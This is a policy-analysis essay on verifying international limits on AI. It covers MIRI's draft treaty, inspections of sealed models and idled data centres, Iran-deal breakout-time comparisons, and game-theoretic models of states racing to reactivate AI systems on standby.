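*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records all traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checks. The proposal doesn't cover finding undeclared chips. Seals and cameras have been used for much longer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing another of the agency's methods, checking building designs for hidden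 rooms.

Inspectors can check workload records by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs. If the results match, the declared jobs probably ran, but the operator may have run other jobs too.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the readiness of periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as "high", meaning that no technological obstacle remains. They rate monitoring through features built into chips as "low", meaning that it lacks even working prototypes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years, using special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified data centre that runs checks without revealing private data.

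### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would cap the total number of calculations used in training and require nearly all AI chips to be kept at monitored sites.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
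| Other training with more than 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored site |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the cluster limit makes a banned training run impractically slow on undeclared chips.

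States would have 120 days to register and gather their larger clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and those of 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Their timetable allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters, much longer than the 120 days in the treaty text.

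A state that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. During the wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. An operator could still erase a running model in minutes, though the chips would remain as evidence. A bigger weakness is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

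The draft's closest equivalent to verified standby is a rule for chips whose use inspectors can't determine. The owner must switch these chips off, and inspectors must continually confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same measure as a last resort, because it eliminates all the economic benefits of running AI on those chips.

#### Limits of the draft for sealed models

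Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty to stop training before dangerous models exist. They say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. If a dangerous model already exists, governments would also have to control inference, which takes more invasive inspection. In August 2025 they thought existing models posed little danger that would require this. Their concern was AI that could help create superintelligence. But a year later OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which shows that companies now have models whose use alone could be dangerous.

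The cluster limit would also let a state secretly run a copy of a sealed model on chips that the treaty doesn't require it to declare. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, and many sealed models would fit.

Better training methods would weaken the treaty too. The draft cites a pace at which the computing needed for training falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and be much harder for inspectors to find. The treaty therefore also bans research that would speed up this trend.

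A state may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its covered chips. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce, since penalties didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the non-proliferation treaty. They also acknowledge governments don't yet have the political will to adopt their proposal.

### Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

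AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states don't need new technology to verify limits on AI. Its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything. AI agents would help them search the records. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the information exists.

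These inspectors would be better than a power meter at verifying standby because they could see which model each job uses. They could also read the vault's access log and notice if a manager asked for the key. To keep an activation secret, many people would have to leave it out of their messages and logs.

The proposal covers only companies that the state declares, so it would miss a military team with its own chips. To find such a team, the article suggests comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with declared chips, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This could reveal a large hidden project but would have the same difficulty detecting a few dozen chips. If a country refused inspectors or sent them home, the article suggests slowing its AI development with export controls or sabotage, but these measures would not verify compliance.

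### Whether better inspection makes agreement harder

Inspectors who see enough to verify standby may also see things the host wants to hide. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, that improving one part of verification can therefore make another part worse.

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI to feed on itself:

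1. A state fears spying, so it restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof needs more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle. Tools that detect a prohibited training run in a data centre's records may also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its chips, or where its bottlenecks are. A state also has to consider what future tools could extract from data it hands over today.

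AI Frontiers replies that inspection would reduce secrecy only slightly because rivals can already steal so much. Employees change jobs, spies recruit insiders, and hackers break into networks. This is a reasonable answer for trade secrets, but it raises a problem for standby, because a rival that can steal models this easily may already have a copy of the one on standby.

A better reply is that checking some parts of standby reveals very little. A hash doesn't disclose the weights, and a meter reading of zero doesn't show how a company trains its models. Inspectors at a switched-off data centre would learn the number and type of its chips and something about the building, but nothing about current work. Daley's argument, whose main example is declared training runs, applies much more strongly to the search for hidden copies, because inspectors doing that have to look inside busy data centres.

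Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what they collect. A jointly trusted panel would test possible ways to cheat, so that opponents couldn't treat every imagined trick as a fatal flaw. Daley doesn't claim this would end the cycle, and calls it a conjecture that such separation can work against a hostile state. Joint tests could begin before a treaty. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban, but methods for AI would have to be ready much sooner. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US government's AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

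### Two states, two vaults

Suppose that two states each seal one model and switch off one data centre with, say, 10,000 chips. Their other data centres keep running permitted models. Each state inspects the other and holds a share of the key to the other's model. Mutual inspection was the most common arrangement in past treaties, according to AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University.

Every week, each state's inspectors do the following:

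- **At the vault**, they compare the seals with photographs, review the camera recordings, recalculate the file's hash and check that nobody has tried to use the key.
- **At the data centre**, they confirm that the main switches are locked off and the backup generators sealed. They read a meter on the supply to the chips and test a random 5% of the chips.
- **Elsewhere**, they compare satellite images, electricity data and chip sales with the list of declared sites.

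| Cheating | Would inspectors catch it? | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the data centre back on | Yes | Minutes with a live meter; otherwise by the next visit |
| Removing thousands of chips | Yes | The same day with live cameras; otherwise by the next visit |
| Replacing 32 chips with dummies, unseen by the cameras | Probably | An 81% chance at the first visit, 96% by the second |
| Opening the vault or swapping the file | Yes | By the next visit |
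| Running an old copy in a busy, declared data centre | Perhaps | Days if the records show it; possibly never |
| Running an old copy on 32 undeclared chips | Probably not | Only if an informant or a spy reveals it |
| Sealing the wrong model at the start | Only during the sealing | Never, if they missed it then |
| Keeping a spare key | No | Only if someone uses it where inspectors can see |

Each dummy chip has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 32 are left out is 0.95³², or about 19%. If inspectors draw a new sample the next week, the chance that both samples contain no dummies is about 4%. Testing more chips would make dummies easier to catch, but it wouldn't reveal a cluster that isn't on the register.

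A model can also start in minutes, so a state that turned on its data centre just after a weekly visit could run the model for almost a week before the next one. Live meters and cameras therefore matter more than visits, which are mainly useful for checking that this equipment still works. Even a prompt alarm may come too late, depending on what the other state can do in response.

The example suggests that both states could be fairly sure the data centres are off and the sealed files are untouched, but neither could be sure that the other has no working copy of its model.

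### When inspectors can verify standby

The difficulty of verification depends mostly on how many chips a model needs to be dangerous. If a model is dangerous only when thousands of copies work together, for example to automate AI research, a violation requires a large data centre, which inspectors have a good chance of finding. If a single copy can help someone make a biological weapon, a few dozen hidden chips are enough, and no current method can verify that the model is on standby. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly predicts that an agreement would cover large clusters but might miss small secret data centres.

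Where the danger does need many chips, verification is realistic under these conditions:

- Inspectors test the model before staff seal it and watch the whole process.
- The idled chips have no power, and live sensors confirm this between visits.
- Every activation needs a key share that the other state or a trusted third party holds.
- Inspectors can account for nearly all large clusters, including those still in use.

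An orderly return to use needs separate checks, because it begins with the same visible events as a violation. In both cases, staff open the vault and power returns to the chips. The states must therefore agree in advance on how to announce an activation and what it may include. The MIRI draft has a useful model in its rules for monitored training, which can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing. For an activation, inspectors would also check:

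- **Before the start**, that the file's hash matches the record, the required wait has passed and the agreed test results are in.
- **During use**, that the model runs only on the declared chips, with the declared network connections and for the declared time.
- **At the end**, that staff have erased or destroyed every decrypted copy and sealed the model again.

The checks at the end are the hardest, because staff had to decrypt the weights to use them. Inspectors can have some confidence that no copy got out if the model ran at a site with no outside connection and no drive left the building. If staff connected the model to the internet to fight a cyberattack, someone could have sent a copy out unnoticed. The other state would then have little reason to believe that the only copy was back in the vault.

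## Breakout time and the race to reactivate

An inspector's warning is useful only if the other state still has time to act on it. Arms-control experts measure this with *breakout time*, the time a party would need to reach a forbidden capability after it decides to break an agreement. For a country without nuclear weapons, the forbidden capability is usually enough uranium or plutonium for one bomb. For a state with a dangerous AI model on standby, it is a running copy of that model.

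### Time to detect and time to respond

A breakout time of *B* protects the other side only if

*B* > *D* + *R*

where *D* is the time it takes to detect a violation and *R* is the time it takes to respond. Olli Heinonen, who once ran inspections for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), estimated these times for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written shortly before the nuclear deal of 2015. If Iran broke a deal openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks. If it hid the work, they would have to analyse samples from its plants, which would take at least two months, and then confirm the findings with a second set, which would take at least another. The agency's board would need a further week or two to take formal action.

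Governments would therefore begin to respond about three and a half months after a hidden violation started. If Iran's breakout time were 12 months, governments would have eight and a half months left for negotiation, sanctions or force. If it were three months, Iran would have enough uranium for a bomb before the board acted. If it were one week, Iran might finish before inspectors noticed even an open violation.

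The same calculation applies to a sealed AI model. If a lock enforces a 30-day delay and inspectors visit every week, the other state has at least 23 days to respond. Heinonen's hardest case is a "sneak-out", in which a country uses secret plants. The AI equivalent is a hidden copy of the weights, which cuts the breakout time to a few minutes. Activation delays can therefore protect a rival only if using the model dangerously takes more chips than a state can hide.

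### The Iran deal as a monitored standby

The Iran deal was the fullest test so far of keeping dangerous equipment on standby under inspection. Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The main limits were on centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and about 90% of the uranium in a bomb.

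According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100, of which 5,060 would keep enriching uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had moved the surplus centrifuges at Natanz, with their pipework, into a hall of the main enrichment plant. The agency monitored the hall continuously and could visit the plant daily. Iran also kept no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, none of it enriched above 3.67%.

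Heinonen's figures show roughly where the deal's 12-month breakout time came from. Making enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work if a country starts with natural uranium, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges does up to one unit a year. At that rate, the 5,060 machines would need about 12 months. Iran's small permitted stock of enriched uranium would shorten this, and slow or broken machines would lengthen it.

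The figures for 2013 to June 2020 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The December 2020 figure comes from an Arms Control Association fact sheet (2021), and the 2024 figure comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

| Date | Breakout time | State of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | More than 10,000 centrifuges running; about 200 kg of uranium at 20% |
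| While Iran kept to the 2015 deal | About 12 months | 5,060 centrifuges enriching; at most 300 kg at 3.67% |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | More than 6,100 basic centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones; 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months | More breaches of the limits |
| November 2024 | A week or less | Inspections delayed |

#### Reversible for both sides

Iran could accept the limits more easily because it still had its centrifuges and could reinstall them if the other parties broke their word. The other parties could restore sanctions. At the United Nations, any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted (Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026).

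Iran took a few steps that were meant to last, such as filling the core vessel of an unfinished reactor with concrete and injecting resin into the pipes of one group of centrifuges. But most of the deal's extra breakout time came from putting centrifuges in storage and limiting uranium, and Iran could reverse both.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In January 2019, American intelligence agencies still judged that the deal was keeping Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits one step at a time. Inspectors saw that by 8 September it was preparing to reinstall pipework at its pilot plant (IAEA, 2019). On 5 November, according to another IAEA report (2019), it asked inspectors to come the next day to Fordow, a site where the deal banned enrichment. It then started enriching uranium there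 again.

The arrangement worked as a warning system. Iran announced its breaches in advance, inspectors confirmed them, and other governments had months to respond. According to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (2021), Iran could still reverse most of the breaches within three months as of early 2021, though it would keep the knowledge it was gaining about advanced centrifuges. But governments never restored the deal, so the extra time achieved little.

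Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. In November 2026, the IAEA still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had declared another enrichment plant in 2025 but never let inspectors see it. Without this information, nobody outside Iran can calculate its breakout time with confidence.

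Breakout time also measures a country's capability rather than its intent. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran's breakout time fell by more than half in a year without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. After making the uranium, Iran would have needed perhaps another year to turn it into a weapon, so governments would have had a second chance to intervene. They would not have that chance with a sealed AI model, because it is ready to use once staff have decrypted and loaded it.

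### An AI pause based on breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the Iran deal's design to a pause in AI development. Governments would allow a model only if a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build a gravely dangerous one from it. In the proposal, a gravely dangerous AI is one that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

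Under one proposal, the true breakout time should be at least a year so that slow institutions have time to react, and governments should aim for longer because the estimates are so uncertain. Governments that aim for three years and get one can still respond, but those that aim for one year and get four months may not be able to.

This target rules out some models that companies already have. The author thought self-improving AI was only one or two years away at the current pace, and called for companies to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Sealing these weights would not be enough, because a state could then skip retraining and wait only for the activation delay.

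Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips. In one example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and *N* chips might be as safe as one that allows the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2*N* chips. The limits would change with events. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could order companies to destroy their best permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released a powerful open-weight model, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may own.

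Destroying weights gives limited protection because the strongest open-weight model would remain. The author estimates that such models are six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding this to the one or two years gives a breakout time of about 18 to 32 months at the current pace, so destruction alone might not reach the two-year minimum. Developers would also redo the lost work faster because they would remember how they did it. Most of the protection would have to come from limits on chips.

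#### Does progress speed up near the threshold?

The proposal assumes that AI progress accelerates as models get better at AI research. If so, lowering the permitted level of capability adds more breakout time than it would if progress were steady. Suppose the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model takes one year. At a steady pace, stopping at 60% of the way instead of 80% would raise the breakout time from one year to two. If the pace doubles with every fifth of the way, the breakout time would rise to three years.

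There is a reasonable argument for the assumption. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that progress has so far been fairly steady, which would make a sudden jump surprising.

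Neither point shows how fast a violator would move during a pause. A secret project would have few chips, and it would have to split them between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Later improvements may also be harder to find. Better models would probably speed up a secret project somewhat, but nobody knows whether the last stage would take half as long or a tenth as long.

The proposal is also wrong to contrast AI with uranium by assuming that every pound of uranium takes the same work. The Arms Control Association explains that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach 90% enrichment, so a country with a stock at 20% is much closer to a bomb than you would guess from the percentages. Uranium differs from AI in that scientists can calculate this effect exactly.

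| What an estimate needs | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The finish line | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | No clear line; self-improvement comes by degrees |
| The starting point | Inspectors weigh the stock and measure its enrichment | Tests may miss some of a model's abilities |
| The speed | The number of centrifuges times their known output | Depends on chips, methods, researchers and help from AI |
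| Possible shortcuts | Better centrifuges, which take years to install in large numbers | Better methods, which people can copy in a day |

Experts disagreed about breakout time even for uranium. Heinonen expected seven or eight months under an early version of the Iran deal that allowed 6,500 centrifuges. The Irish Times' *How long would it take Iran to build a nuclear bomb?* estimated at least a year, but quoted the nuclear analyst David Albright as saying eight to ten months. An estimate for AI could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the proposal allows for this error by aiming for three years to be sure of one.

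### The race to reactivate

Breakout time matters most when both sides have a dangerous AI system on standby. Either state may rush to reactivate its own system for fear that the other will do so first. Critics of nuclear de-alerting warned of the same problem with missiles. The simple game below shows when this fear is enough to end the standby. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

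| | B stays on standby | B reactivates |
|---|---|---|
| A stays on standby | A 10, B 10 | A −20, B 6 |
| A reactivates | A 6, B −20 | A −5, B −5 |

If both states stay on standby, neither gains by reactivating alone, because it would get 6 instead of 10. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. But mutual reactivation is an equilibrium too, because a state that stays on standby while its rival reactivates gets −20 instead of −5. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

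Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will reactivate. On average, standby is worth 10 − 30*p* to A and reactivating is worth 6 − 11*p*, so standby is better as long as *p* is below 4/19, or about 21%. In quiet times *p* may easily stay below that threshold, but one alarming intelligence report could push it above, even if B has no intention of reactivating.

A larger first-mover advantage makes the situation much worse. If reactivating alone is worth 15 instead of 6, each state does better by reactivating, no matter what the other does. Both then end up with −5 instead of the 10 they would each get by staying on standby. Trust cannot help, because a state that is certain its rival will stay on standby still gains by reactivating.

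An AI system could bring such an advantage if it could disable the rival's data centres quickly enough to stop the rival's model from starting. The advantage is smaller if the system endangers its own owner. A state that expects to lose control of its model gains little by starting it first, whereas one that has secretly learned to control its model may see a gain of 15 where its rival sees 6.

#### What delays change

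Activation delays help if they give the rival time to respond before the first mover can use its advantage. Suppose the first-mover advantage is 15, and let *q* be the chance that the rival detects the reactivation and starts its own system in time. Then both states get −5 with probability *q*, and otherwise the first mover gets 15 and the rival gets −20.

| Chance that the rival responds in time | Value of moving first | Value for the other state | Standby is better while *p* is below |
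|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | −20 | Never better |
| 25% | 10 | −16.25 | 0% |
| 50% | 5 | −12.5 | 40% |
| 80% | −1 | −8 | 79% |

Mutual standby becomes an equilibrium again when the chance of a timely response exceeds 25%. At 80%, it remains stable even if the states are quite suspicious of each other, because a state loses less by waiting and gains nothing by reactivating first.

The length of the delay is not what determines the first mover's lead. If A's delay is *T*_A, B's is *T*_B, and B starts its own countdown as soon as it detects A's, then A's system runs alone for

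*D* + *T*_B − *T*_A

If A and B have equal delays, A's lead equals the detection time, *D*. If both delays are 30 days and a live meter detects the reactivation within an hour, A leads by at most an hour. If inspectors come once a week instead, A can lead by up to a week. If A's delay is five days and B's is 30, A leads by 25 days even if B learns of the reactivation instantly, so unequal delays can be more dangerous than short, equal ones.

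A long delay matters because it gives leaders time to talk, as in a nuclear race. With 30-day delays and an alarm within an hour, they have almost the whole month to find out whether the first countdown was a mistake and to cancel both countdowns. With three-day delays and weekly visits, A's system could be running before anyone asks about it. A delay that the rival can't see gives leaders no extra time to talk.

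### Promising not to use an advantage

A state could also make reactivation less tempting by showing that it would not use a lead to crush its rivals. Patell and Guest study how the United States could do this if it built far more powerful AI than anyone else. They worry that its adversaries might otherwise start a war to stop it. A state that breaks out of standby first would face the same problem, though their paper isn't about standby.

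Ordinary promises are weak here for two reasons. Patell and Guest call the first the *power shift problem*. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that has gained enormous wealth and military power from AI. The second is the *type shift problem*. Leaders who sincerely mean to keep a promise can change their minds once domination is within reach, or new leaders can replace them.

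In one of their models, a state can face a fixed penalty for exploiting its advantage. An aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. In the game above, where moving first gains 15 and mutual standby is worth 10, a penalty of more than 5 would make mutual standby an equilibrium. A penalty that will still hurt after the shift in power is hard to find. Money that a state spends beforehand to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive state would also spend it and then attack.

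Patell and Guest discuss three more speculative ways to make a promise credible:

- **Escrow.** The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. AI chips are a good candidate, because it could keep them in another country and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Nobody knows how large the stake must be, and a state with powerful AI might take it back by force.
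- **Active shields.** The country would rely on weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Its rivals would have to be sure that these made up enough of its arsenal and that it wasn't building ordinary weapons as well. Either side might also trick the sensors, one to unlock the weapons and the other to keep them locked.
- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of a first strike would trigger the loss of important assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the automatic return of sanctions on Iran. An enemy could fake the evidence, and the country might build new AI systems that the trigger didn't cover.

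Two of these could be adapted to standby. A state could put the chips for its sealed model in a neutral country, or agree that its other large data centres would lose power if anyone opened the vault without notice. But under the second arrangement a false alarm would cause serious damage, so the state's rival would have a reason to trigger one.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they don't claim that restraint is the best strategy. If adversaries are sure that America will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against them, these measures probably won't reassure them completely. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if adversaries are unsure, because a modest increase in confidence may then be enough to prevent a war. Adversaries may also need reassurance only until they catch up.

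### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence instead of reassurance. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so each will threaten to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres or widen the conflict.

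They think this is already the default and needs no long treaty negotiations. They dismiss voluntary pauses because militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and each side would expect the other to cheat. But they do want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and they suggest a joint off-switch.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate of each:

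1. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
2. If so, it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that the threat of sabotage restrains the United States. The estimate is rough, but it shows that restraint depends on several conditions all being met. Delaney also notes that there is no obvious moment to attack, because a state could expand its computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. Even in a standoff, each side would feel pressure to defect first unless it could verify what the other was doing.

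A standby agreement would provide some of what this form of deterrence lacks. Opening a vault without notice is a much clearer breach than a gradual increase in research, and inspectors can report it more reliably than spies can. An activation delay would also give the two sides time to settle the matter before anyone attacked.

The two approaches conflict over security, though. Sabotage deters only if AI projects are easy to attack. Delaney suggests that people who favour sabotage should not want AI companies to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see into their projects and disrupt them. A sealed model needs that level of security to keep thieves out. Sabotage also does little against a copy running on a few dozen hidden chips.

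States need some way to respond to a breach of an agreement, and short activation delays limit their options. Iran's 12-month breakout time left room for sanctions and diplomacy. If an AI system can go from sealed to running in a week, sanctions will come too late, and the other state can only talk, attack or reactivate its own system. To rely on peaceful pressure, both sides would need delays of several months, which would make their systems useless in nearly any emergency.

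Iran's case also shows that military force can damage verification. Before the attacks of June 2025, inspectors visited its facilities almost every day. In the months before November 2026, they saw only the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action had twice followed IAEA findings. If a state expects a rival to bomb its data centres because of what inspectors find, it has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.
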